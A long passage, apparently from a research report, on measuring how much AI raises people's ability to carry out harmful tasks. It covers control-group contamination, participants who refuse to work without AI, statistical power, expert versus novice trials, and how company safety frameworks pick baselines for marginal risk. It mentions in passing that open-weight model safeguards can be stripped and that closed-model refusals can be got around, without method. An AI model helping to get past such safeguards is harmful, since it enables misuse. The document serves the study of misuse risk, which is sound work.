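
In Active Site's laboratory trial, contamination was probably too small to matter, unless many people in the control group used AI without reporting it. Hong and colleagues report that the four who admitted using AI did so in at most a quarter of sessions. Even if those four had gained the full benefit of AI, *q* would be about 5%, and a 40-point effect would have been measured as 38 points.

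The control group can also get AI help through other people. Participants who share a classroom or an employer may pass on what a chatbot told them, which biases the result in the same direction as secret use.

### People who won't work without AI

The best-documented case of refusal comes from METR's experiments with software developers. The first, in early 2025, had 16 developers, according to Fortune, and found that AI made tasks take 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In both experiments, developers described each task they planned to do on their own projects, and METR then randomly assigned the task to allow or forbid AI.

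METR (2026) reports that this design had largely stopped working. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose AI improves the results of half the population by 40 points and of the other half by 10, so the average is 25. If 60% of the people in the high-gain half refuse to take part, those who remain make up 20% of the population, alongside the 50% with low gains. The average gain among participants is

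$$\frac{0.2 \times 40 + 0.5 \times 10}{0.7} \approx 18.6$$

The trial could be flawless for the people in it and still understate the population's average by a quarter. More generally, if *g* is a person's gain and *s* is the probability that the person takes part, then

$$E[g \mid \text{takes part}] = E[g] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,s)}{E[s]}$$

Refusals bias the average only if developers' willingness to take part is related to how much they actually gain from AI. Developers decide based on the gain they expect, and METR's earlier work showed that their estimates of AI speedups can be unreliable, so the bias is less certain than the arithmetic implies. Still, these expectations probably have some basis, since a developer who expects to save 18 hours on a task will probably save at least part of that time. METR is therefore probably right that its estimate is a lower bound, but nobody knows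 how far it falls below the true value.

The estimates are imprecise. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. A fairly small number of missing tasks could also change these averages a lot. If the new recruits had withheld one task in five, and AI would have halved the time on those tasks, the average saving across all their tasks would have been about 13% instead of 4%.

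METR thinks AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026, but it treats the data behind the change from 19% slower to 18% faster as only very weak evidence of how much more. Only ten of the original developers returned, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to say how long any one task took.

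Some participants dropped tasks after random assignment had ruled out AI, and one completed none of their no-AI tasks. This is a more serious problem than holding tasks back before assignment, which removes them from both conditions and keeps the comparison fair for the tasks that remain. Dropping tasks after assignment removes them only from the no-AI condition, so if developers drop the slowest ones, working without AI looks faster than it is.

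Refusal seems to be a smaller problem when people are not used to doing the task with AI. In Active Site's trial, 12 of the 76 people in the control group fell short of the attendance target, compared with 13 of the 77 in the AI group, so going eight weeks without AI did not make novices less likely to meet it. In the Argentine experiment, 66% of the control group and 64% of the AI group finished. These figures don't cover people who never signed up, though, and Active Site excluded anyone who refused random assignment.

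AI in search results, secret use of AI and refusals all tend to reduce measured uplift, so they are unlikely to explain a large effect such as the one in Anthropic's planning trial. But they could make a real effect look small or absent, so a finding of little or no uplift needs stronger evidence that the control group did not use AI.

### Control groups without human help

Strict enforcement can solve these problems but make the study less realistic. Critics of Active Site's ban on outside help object that someone planning harm would not accept such limits and might, for example, email a professor under some pretext.

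The limits applied to both groups, so they did not bias the estimate for people working under those rules. But AI might add more or less for people who can also get human help. A two-by-two design, which tests every combination of AI and human help, would show which. The table gives invented success rates for two possible outcomes.

| | Neither | AI only | Human help only | Both | Uplift without human help | Uplift with human help |
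|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI substitutes for human help | 20% | 50% | 40% | 55% | 30 points | 15 points |
| AI and human help reinforce each other | 20% | 30% | 30% | 60% | 10 points | 30 points |

A trial that blocks human help can only measure the uplift without it. If AI does much the same job as a knowledgeable friend, that figure is too high for anyone who has such a friend. If the friend makes the AI more useful, it is too low. Write *U*₀ for the uplift without human help, *I* for the uplift with human help minus *U*₀, and *h* for the share of relevant people who have help. The average uplift in real life is then

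$$U_0 + hI$$

If *h* is one half, the real average is 22.5 points in the first case, where the trial reports 30, and 20 points in the second, where it reports 10.

Both cases are plausible. A chatbot can answer many of the questions people take to forums, which suggests that it could substitute for them. But Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognize wrong answers or know what to ask next. One person with some training might have caught the models' mistakes in DNA assembly and made the rest of their advice far more useful.

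The Argentine experiment is a rough parallel, with education in place of human help. People with more education scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people with less when neither group had AI, but only 0.14 higher when both did, because AI helped the less educated more. So AI partly substituted for education, at least on a short writing and reasoning task. This is weak evidence about laboratory work, where a mistake can ruin weeks of effort and good judgment about AI's advice may matter more.

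Running all four conditions would be expensive. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, testing an interaction of this kind takes about four times as many participants as testing a main effect, or around 600 people for a trial like Active Site's. A cheaper option is to let both groups use forums, email and friends, and vary only the AI. That gives a more realistic estimate, but the people who answer the control group's questions may consult a chatbot first, giving the control group indirect help from AI.

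Researchers could avoid this by supplying the human help themselves, as Los Alamos did in its pilot. They would need firm rules for giving it, and Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a clear standard for when observers should step in, so that they don't contaminate the results.

### How well the remedies work

Activity logs and screen recordings can detect AI use on a device that the researchers control, but not on a participant's own phone. Some practitioners in the interview study suggested removing participants who are caught using AI. This undoes part of the randomization, because the corresponding people stay in the AI group. Removing them understates uplift if people cheat when they are struggling, since the remaining control group is unusually able, and overstates it if the most resourceful people cheat. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a main analysis that keeps everyone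 in their original group, with an estimate of the effect of actual AI use as a check. This is better than removing people, although the main analysis will still understate uplift if many people cheated.

Locked laptops prevent more cheating than monitoring does. Active Site supplied Chromebooks and kept the two groups in separate spaces. This setup suits laboratory work because participants have to come in to do it. It would suit METR's developers much less well, since they were working on their own projects. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that participants may consult AI tools after hours, which a filter on a study laptop cannot prevent.

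Practitioners also proposed an amnesty at the end of a study, in which people can admit to using AI without penalty. This takes little effort and provides an estimate of *q*, which researchers can correct for by dividing the measured uplift by 1 − *q*. Some people still won't admit to using AI, so the correction will usually be too small. An amnesty is most useful as a check on technical controls and can't replace them.

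Bonuses for success help a study imitate the persistence of a determined attacker, which is why McCaslin and colleagues recommend incentives, but bonuses also reward cheating. The flat hourly pay in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks reduced the temptation to cheat, and perhaps participants' effort too. Bonuses make most sense where the researchers control the equipment.

None of this helps with people who refuse to take part. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose themselves. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the tasks they most want AI for, but may be less like their real work. Another option is to assign each developer to work either with AI or without it for the whole study. This makes developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more people would probably decline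 if they risked losing AI for that long.

The most ambitious remedy is to simulate the internet as it was before AI became widespread. McCaslin and colleagues cite Anthropic's description of a control condition with "2023 level online resources", and they note that parts of the web already differ considerably from 2023. Popular Science's *How to glimpse a pre-AI internet* describes a small version, a browser extension called Slop Evader that limits searches to pre-AI archives on a handful of sites, including Reddit and YouTube. The artist and engineer Tega Brain made it to draw attention to the spread of AI content, and it falls far short of a full research environment.

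Even with a much better archive, a date filter would remove everything posted since the cut-off date, including human-made videos and papers. If the AI group keeps today's web, the trial measures the effect of the model plus several years of ordinary additions to the web, and so overstates what the model adds. Giving both groups the old web solves this, but then the result applies to people who combine a current model with an outdated web. Participants would also still know what they have learned since the cut-off date, some of it from AI.

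### The case for an artificial control

An artificial no-AI condition can still be the right choice when the aim is to find out what AI contributes to the work. Cruces and colleagues openly gave up the realism of a workplace because employers tend to hire people with similar education, which would have hidden the differences they wanted to study. Active Site's restrictions similarly kept the results from depending on who had a helpful contact.

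Later teams can also repeat an artificial condition more easily than a natural one, because a fixed list of permitted resources gives each trial roughly the same starting point, while the tools people normally use change from month to month.

An artificial control can sometimes provide a ceiling on uplift as well. If AI substitutes for human help, isolated people gain the most from it, so a small uplift among them would suggest that better-connected people also gain little. This inference fails if AI and human help reinforce each other, because a group with one competent biologist might then gain far more than isolated novices. Evaluators therefore need evidence that AI substitutes for human help before they treat the result as a ceiling.

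They should also be careful about using the result to predict real-world harm. Multiplying the uplift from a trial like Active Site's by the number of likely attackers would assume that each attacker works alone, sends no email, and would otherwise have no AI.

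## Who takes part and how often they succeed without AI

Uplift trials about misuse use volunteers as stand-ins for attackers. The choice of volunteers and task largely determines how often the control group succeeds. That success rate limits how large an uplift can be and how small an uplift the trial can detect.

### Stand-ins for malicious actors

Seven of the 16 studies covered in interviews by Paskov and colleagues were at least partly about worst-case misuse. The volunteers who stand in for attackers in such studies differ from real attackers in motivation, incentives and constraints. A determined attacker may keep going for months after a volunteer would have given up, which raises the attacker's chance of success both with AI and without it. Uplift is the difference between those two chances, so the volunteers' result is wrong for attackers only if AI raises the attackers' chance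 by a different amount.

Volunteers could overstate or understate the uplift. They would overstate it if persistence can substitute for AI, since a patient person eventually finds the right video. But they would understate it if AI mainly helps people who keep checking and retrying its advice. Researchers could test this by offering some participants much larger rewards for success and seeing whether the uplift changes.

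Participants' knowledge is easier to match than their motivation. Gupta and colleagues set knowledge requirements for each type of weapon. For the chemical and biological scenarios, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a major or minor in the field. The nuclear scenario had a maximum but no minimum. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered.

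"Novice" still covers quite different people. In Active Site's laboratory trial, half of the participants came from biological fields, although most had little practical experience. A biology student who has never grown cells knows what to type into a search engine, so the internet alone is worth more to that student than to the English and philosophy graduates in some other trials. (Ecologists face a similar choice when they decide which species belong in a source pool.)

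### Skill at using AI

People also differ in how much they can benefit from a model. An AI company employee interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected complete beginners to show little uplift, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning about AI.

In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI scored 25% on a test of molecular biology, while the best model working alone scored 49%. Participants would have nearly doubled their scores by copying that model's answers. They had no way of knowing which model was best, so this comparison overstates how much better use of AI could have raised their scores, but the gap is still large.

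The laboratory evidence is less clear. Hong and colleagues report that participants' use of AI ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Previous experience with AI did not significantly change how much AI access helped people grow cells, but a trial this size could easily miss such a difference.

Practitioners suggested screening participants for AI skill, training them, or balancing the groups on previous experience. Chance differences in skill between the groups are mainly a problem for trials with five or ten people per group. Even in a large trial, the result describes users whose average skill is similar to the participants'. If a model will be available for years, its users will probably get better at using it. Adding an intensively trained group would show how much that improvement could change the estimate.

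### Floors and ceilings

Suppose AI triples everyone's odds of success on every task. The table shows how much the success rate would rise for tasks of different difficulty, next to the smallest rise that a trial with 76 people per group could detect with 80% *power*. This means that if the true rise were that large, 80% of such trials would find a statistically significant difference.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Rise | Smallest detectable rise |
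|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2 points | 11 points |
| 6% | 16% | 10 points | 15 points |
| 20% | 43% | 23 points | 20 points |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points | 22 points |
| 80% | 92% | 12 points | 15 points |
| 95% | 98% | 3 points | None |

AI triples the odds of success in every row, but the trial could reliably detect this only when 20% or 50% of participants succeed without AI. At 1%, there is a *floor effect*, because the task is so hard that even tripled odds produce few successes. At 95%, there is a *ceiling effect*, because even a perfect model could add only 5 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 150 people per group. If everyone in the control group succeeds, the trial can't show any uplift in the success rate.

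Active Site's trial had a floor effect because few people in the control group succeeded. The main outcome required participants to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. Before the trial, the researchers used pilot simulations to estimate that 53% of the control group would grow cells, 58.5% would assemble DNA, 42% would produce the virus and 18.8% would do all three. In the trial, 55% grew cells, but only about 18% assembled the DNA, 12% produced the virus and 6.6% did all three.

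In the small pilot at Los Alamos, by contrast, four of the five people in the control group passed the first stage, so AI could add at most one success there. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that very few people in the control group, or none, should be able to complete a good task. They suggest making tasks harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabeled samples.

This advice avoids ceiling effects but makes floor effects more likely. A control group that almost never succeeds is useful only if AI enables many people to succeed, and in Active Site's trial it didn't. Their suggestion to divide the procedure into independent segments is better. Everyone attempts each segment, even after failing the one before, so researchers get information about the late stages from every participant. But success at separate segments doesn't show that anyone could complete the whole procedure.

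### What 76 people per group can detect

The detectable rises in the table come from a standard approximation. To detect a rise from *p*₀ to *p*₁, each group needs about

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

people. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a rise from 6% to 21%, this gives

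$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{0.0564 + 0.1659}{0.0225} \approx 77$$

With groups of this size, Active Site's trial could reliably detect a rise of about 15 percentage points, which would have more than tripled the success rate. Detecting a doubling, from 6% to 12%, would have required about 350 people per group.

Hong and colleagues had planned for a larger effect. They expected AI to raise success from 18.8% to 40.4%, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give them 90% power to detect that rise. They also planned a one-sided test, which looks only for better results in the AI group. With a 6% baseline, a one-sided test lowers the smallest detectable rise to about 13 percentage points, but so few people succeeded that the researchers had to switch to a more conservative test. After the trial, they estimated that they had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds of success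 (from a 6.6% success rate to about 17%) and only 36% power to detect a doubling (to about 12%).

### What a non-significant result leaves open

When the usual test against zero finds no significant difference, zero uplift remains possible, but so do the many other values inside the confidence interval.

For Active Site's main outcome, the AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the control group's, with a 95% interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. A true rise of 5 points is therefore compatible with the data. The trial was underpowered, but its interval still excludes the 15-point rise that forecasters had predicted and the researchers' own figure of 21.6 points.

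An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that there is a difference large enough to matter, and checks whether the data rule it out. Researchers choose a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter. At the 5% level, a trial passes if the whole 90% interval lies inside that margin. Active Site's 90% interval runs from about −8 to 5 points, so the trial would pass with a margin of 10 points either way and fail with a margin of 5. Researchers therefore need to choose the margin before they see the data.

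Safety decisions usually call for a *threshold test*, which checks whether uplift exceeds a dangerous level. The next table applies a threshold of 10 points to Active Site's result and four invented ones.

| Trial | Estimated uplift | 95% interval | Different from zero? | Above 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 points | −8 to 16 | Not shown | Unresolved |
| B | 4 points | 1 to 7 | Yes | No |
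| C | 12 points | 3 to 21 | Yes | Unresolved |
| D | 18 points | 12 to 24 | Yes | Yes |
| Active Site | −1.4 points | −9.9 to 6.9 | Not shown | No |

Trials A and B have the same estimate, but only B's result is reassuring. B's effect is statistically significant but too small to cross the threshold. A's result is not significant, and it is still compatible with an effect of 16 points. A developer's policy needs a rule for unresolved results like A's. If they count as passes, developers can pass by running small trials.

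### The threshold-exceedance framework

Gupta and colleagues' July 2026 framework is a detailed attempt to set such rules in advance. It specifies who counts as a non-expert, which threats a study covers, and what counts as uplift. Its core criterion is the test for material uplift described earlier, and others cover the quality of the model's instructions and how likely the plans are to work.

The table below lists the results by domain for three groups, in this order: people who revised their plans with the model on a second day, people who never had it, and people who had it from the start. The groups add up to 531, although the researchers give a total of 527. The last two columns show how likely experts thought plans made with the model were to succeed, with the framework's thresholds in brackets.

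| Domain | Group sizes | Material uplift | Instructions rated expert-level | Delivering the weapon | Mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45, 47, 45 | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | 45, 45, 49 | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | 43, 42, 35 | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | 45, 44, 46 | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

The nuclear scenario was about smuggling material, so its "delivery" figure refers to smuggling. All four domains easily passed the criteria on instructions, which required only 10% of ratings to be expert-level, so these criteria did little to distinguish the domains.

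The framework's core criterion requires a statistically significant difference from zero and an estimated uplift of at least 10% of a score's scale. Despite its name, it doesn't test whether the true uplift reaches that threshold, so a result like trial C's would count as material even though the true uplift might be only 3 points. Failing the criterion also doesn't show that uplift is below 10%. The researchers corrected for testing many scores at once, which makes false alarms rarer but real uplift easier to miss.

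Requiring uplift in both new and revised plans has the same effect. Gupta and colleagues argue that this requirement gives confidence that an improvement is more than noise. But they also report that in at least one domain there were significant changes in opposite directions for the two kinds of plan, and an attacker needs only one way of using a model to work.

Some of the scores were also too low for material uplift to be possible, since that required a rise of 10 points. Technical experts gave biological plans made with the model an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon, so the rise would have been only 7 points even if plans made without it had scored zero. Other scores, such as technical accuracy, may have had more room to rise.

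The thresholds for success come from records of real plots. Attackers used a chemical agent in 214 of 387 chemical plots, so the chemical threshold is 55%. They used a radiological agent in only 3 of 42 radiological plots, so that threshold is 7%. The threshold is therefore lowest where past attackers mostly failed. The chemical plans, at 11%, would have passed the radiological threshold, and the radiological plans, at 23%, would have missed the biological one. This criterion has no control group, so it measures how good the plans were, not how much the model improved them.

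### Novices or experts

Most uplift trials study novices, and critics argue that this is the wrong group. Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for leaving experts out. The better one is that most safety frameworks focus on whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. The other is that experts' existing ability would inflate the measured effect. This is mistaken for a controlled trial, because existing ability raises both groups' scores and cancels out, and near a ceiling it makes the effect smaller.

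There are also far more novices. Suppose that one person in a million would try to kill huge numbers of people. That is about 300 of the roughly 300 million people in the United States, but only 0.2 of the roughly 200,000 people with biology PhDs. Even if AI raised those experts' chance of success from 0% to 100%, it would add only 0.2 successful attacks. Raising the novices' chance of success by 0.07 percentage points would add about as many.

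So expert uplift matters more than novice uplift only if novices gain almost nothing, or if experts are much more likely to try or would do much more damage. Past attacks give the critics some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and American investigators blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on a senior biodefense researcher. These cases are too few to establish a rate, but they make it doubtful that experts and novices are equally likely to attempt an attack.

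The critics' strongest argument is that people with training will probably benefit from a model before novices do, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. A developer that waits for novices to succeed may get its warning too late. This is a good reason to also study experts and people in between, such as those with a bachelor's degree and some laboratory experience. This middle group far outnumbers PhDs and may sometimes succeed at tasks that novices fail.

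Expert trials need harder tasks, since a virologist may almost always succeed at routine cell culture without AI. Such tasks exist, as experts without AI scored only 22% to 33% on three of Zhang and colleagues' biology tests. The researcher writing for METR says laboratory trials would be harder to run because expert teams are hard to recruit, success in original research is hard to define, and dangerous subjects need closer oversight. The researcher recommends starting pilots now.

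### Experts as their own controls

Experts also vary widely. One may be a researcher three years past a PhD and another a professor with 20 years in virology, so a small trial could easily end up with unequal groups. One proposal for dealing with this is a *crossover design*, in which each expert does one task with the internet alone and a similar task with AI. Half of the experts, chosen at random, do the AI task first.

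If scores vary equally with and without AI, a crossover trial, which tests each person in both conditions, needs (1 − *ρ*)/2 times as many people as a trial with separate groups to reach the same precision, where *ρ* is the correlation between a person's two scores. With a correlation of 0.6, 20 experts in a crossover trial would give as precise an estimate as 100 split between separate groups.

The main weakness is that people learn. Let *τ* be the true uplift, *π* the gain on the second task from ordinary practice, and *λ* any extra gain on the no-AI task from what people learned from the AI beforehand. The measured difference between the AI task and the no-AI task is *τ* + *π* for people who start without AI, and *τ* − *π* − *λ* for people who start with it. The average is

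$$\frac{(\tau + \pi) + (\tau - \pi - \lambda)}{2} = \tau - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

When each participant works both with and without AI, and half use the AI first, the effects of practice cancel out, but what people learn from the AI can still raise their later no-AI scores. If the true uplift is 20 points and people who use the AI first keep 10 of those points in their no-AI task, the measured uplift is 15. Researchers running drug trials avoid this problem by waiting for the first drug to leave the body, but people don't lose knowledge in the same way. Researchers could use tasks that draw on different knowledge, though such tasks are harder to match for difficulty. At a minimum, each task should appear equally often with and without AI.

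How much carried-over learning matters depends on the task. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the novices who alternated between conditions could have learned plenty of virology from the models. Yet they scored only 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test without AI, so carried-over learning can have added at most a few points to that score, compared with an uplift of 23 points. Experts might carry over much more, because they understand and remember more of what a model tells them.

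The effect of practice cancels only if the order of conditions varies. The order was fixed for Gupta and colleagues' revised plans, so that comparison measures *τ* + *π*.

A crossover design removes differences in how well experts perform without AI, but AI may still help a junior researcher far more than a professor. With 20 experts, the average uplift would then depend heavily on how many of each the researchers recruited.

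## Comparing with the past, earlier models or competitors' models

Developers and governments often judge a model against a baseline outside the trial, such as the technology of an earlier year, the same company's previous model, or what other companies already offer. The idea of marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond such a baseline, spread through AI policy in 2024 during a debate over whether companies should publish the weights of powerful models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone run and modify it). Opponents pointed out that users can strip the safeguards from such a model and that nobody can recall it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that open models should be judged by how much risk they add beyond closed models and older tools such as web search, and that existing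 research had mostly not established this.

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but they worry that some companies now measure it relative to their competitors. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a rival had caused more deaths.

Other industries compare new systems with existing ones. European transport regulation, for example, has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the current state of the art. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar comparison for AI systems that take over an existing process, because evaluators often don't know the right answers they would need to score either the AI system or the process. But in those cases the new system replaces the old one, so total risk doesn't rise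 if the new one is no more dangerous. A new AI model is usually used alongside existing models, so it can add to total risk even if it is no more dangerous than they are.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, divides possible reference points into two types. A *pre-AI baseline* leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

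### A fixed past date

Anthropic and OpenAI have both defined thresholds for biological weapons relative to the resources of a fixed year. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists the thresholds of six member companies. Anthropic compared what attackers could do with full access to a model to what they could do with "2023-level online resources". It assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialized expertise at the start. OpenAI compared novices who had the model with novices who had unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

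The difference between those years matters because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The tools of 2021 therefore exclude modern chatbots, while the online resources of 2023 could include GPT-4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is clearer about which AI models the baseline includes for one threshold, which covers models that let a well-funded team develop novel weapons without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. It compares against a world that has only "the best AI models as of 2023". That is a pre-AI baseline only if GPT-4 doesn't count as modern AI, so evaluators who use a past year should also say which AI models they include.

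The forum argues that a fixed year prevents "shifting goalposts". If the reference point improves as fast as the models do, measured uplift can stay flat or fall while people become able to do far more harm. A fixed year is therefore the right reference for decisions about overall danger, such as whether models need strong safeguards at all.

In a longer report from June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum gives several arguments against "static historical standards", or thresholds that never move. Threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. A company that keeps to an old standard while its rivals don't may also fall behind, and may be unable to maintain that standard without common industry standards. Changing threats are a real problem for measurement. Competition is an objection only to acting on the measurement, so a company can still report uplift since 2023 and explain why it is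 releasing the model anyway.

Anthropic also uses the past as a reference for how fast AI itself improves. One way to reach its threshold for automated AI research is for the rate of progress to double, measured partly against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified how this applies if progress would have slowed without AI. If the rate would have halved but AI tools kept it constant, AI has doubled it relative to what would have happened otherwise, but not relative to the past, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway acceleration, which a constant rate does not indicate. A recorded rate is also easier to check than an estimate of how fast the field would have moved without AI. The choice may soon have consequences. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*,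 from November 2026, reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it might reach the threshold soon.

### The developer's previous model

A developer can compare a model with its predecessor to find out whether the last safety assessment still applies. This is the easiest comparison to make, because the developer has both models and can test them with the same safeguards switched on or off. The British government's AI Safety Institute made such a comparison in 2024, when Anthropic upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

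Comparing a new model with the previous one causes problems when a company uses the comparison to decide whether the new model is safe enough. Suppose that 20% of people succeed at some harmful task with the tools they have now, and that a company may release any model that adds less than 5 percentage points to the success rate. If it releases ten models in a row, and each adds 2 points over the one before, every model passes but the success rate rises to 40%.

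| Release | Success rate | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | | |
| 1 | 22% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 24% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 26% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 40% | 2 points | 20 points |

Every release passes, and the success rate doubles. If *R*ₖ is the success rate after release *k*, the intermediate rates cancel when one adds up the increases:

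$$\sum_{k=1}^{10}(R_k - R_{k-1}) = R_{10} - R_0 = 20 \text{ points}$$

The third release would have broken the limit if it had been measured from the starting point. Making the whole improvement in a single release would also have broken it, so the rule gives companies an incentive to split an improvement into smaller releases. The rule also gets weaker as success rates approach 100%.

The rule is also very hard to check with a trial. To have an 80% chance of showing that the first release, which truly adds 2 points, adds less than 5, each group would need about

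$$n \approx (1.645 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.22 \times 0.78}{(0.05 - 0.02)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

people, where 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level. That is about four times as many people in total as the Argentine experiment had. Detecting the full 20-point rise takes only about 80 people per group. Nor can evaluators get the total by adding up ten small trials. If each estimate had a margin of error of 10 points either way, the sum would have a margin of about 32.

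Anthropic's current policy avoids part of this problem. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and it must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. The reference point therefore stays fixed until a new analysis appears, so several small improvements can add up to a significant one. The regular reports must also assess the total risk that remains after safeguards, which includes any risk added by a series of small improvements.

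### The best model already available

A company deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know what attackers could do with the models they already have. Several safety frameworks refer to this. Microsoft's 2025 framework considered how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Meta's framework from the same year set a higher bar, under which a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model".

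Meta's test gives an odd result when two companies release equally capable models in the same week and either model would be enough for an attack. Without the first model, attackers could use the second, and vice versa. Neither model is essential, so both stay below the threshold, although withholding both would prevent the attack.

In the discussion of *Marginal risk is BS*, a LessWrong post, one participant suggested that because there are only three to ten leading AI developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. This is roughly true if the risks are small. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total is 2.97%, and the third developer accounts for 0.98 points of it, about a third. But if each has an 80% chance, a figure from one of the replies, the total is 99.2% with three developers and 96%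 with two, so the third adds 3.2 points, about a thirtieth of the total. When the industry as a whole is extremely dangerous, each developer can therefore truthfully claim that it adds little to the total risk.

Some courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. No single mine could have prevented the disease by taking precautions, but some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable.

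Alaga and Chen's main concern about post-AI baselines is the accumulation shown in the table above. Each model may look safe next to those already available while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Risk can accumulate faster across an industry than within one company. The ten releases in the table could come from five companies with two releases each, and every company could then say that it had added only 4 points. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. At that pace, "the best model already available" can change several times a year, and a result reported without the model's name and the date soon becomes impossible to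 interpret.

Under Alaga and Chen's recommendations, developers can keep using post-AI baselines but should state which type of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last recommendation is the hardest to follow because no single company controls the combined risk. Stating the baseline takes almost no effort, and a developer could go further and report uplift against both types.

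Evaluators also can't always test an available model in the right form. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without safeguards, but an outside evaluator of a competitor's closed model normally gets the version that refuses dangerous requests. A developer that compares this version with its own model without safeguards will overstate how much danger its own model adds, at least for attackers who know how to get around the refusals. Companies can solve this by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but this requires rivals to cooperate.

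### A competitor's model with weaker safeguards

When a rival releases a dangerous model with little protection, companies must instead decide whether their own safeguards are still worthwhile. By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some references were indirect, such as Amazon's mention of "existing tools".

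OpenAI had the most explicit clause, in the marginal risk section of its *Preparedness Framework*, as updated in April 2025. Its first framework, from 2023, had no such clause. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

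OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework to the company's newest model.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework is stricter than its February 2025 version in one way and looser in another. Under the February version, adoption of the measures could depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. The September version dropped that provision. Both versions let the company lower the security around a model that is not meaningfully more capable than others already available. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the February version referred to available models that had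 "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In September, the comparison was with publicly available models that have weaker security. Under that wording, a rival's weaker security could justify lowering Google DeepMind's, even if the rival's model had already contributed to serious harm.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to regulate. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic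 models without safeguards that keep risks acceptable.

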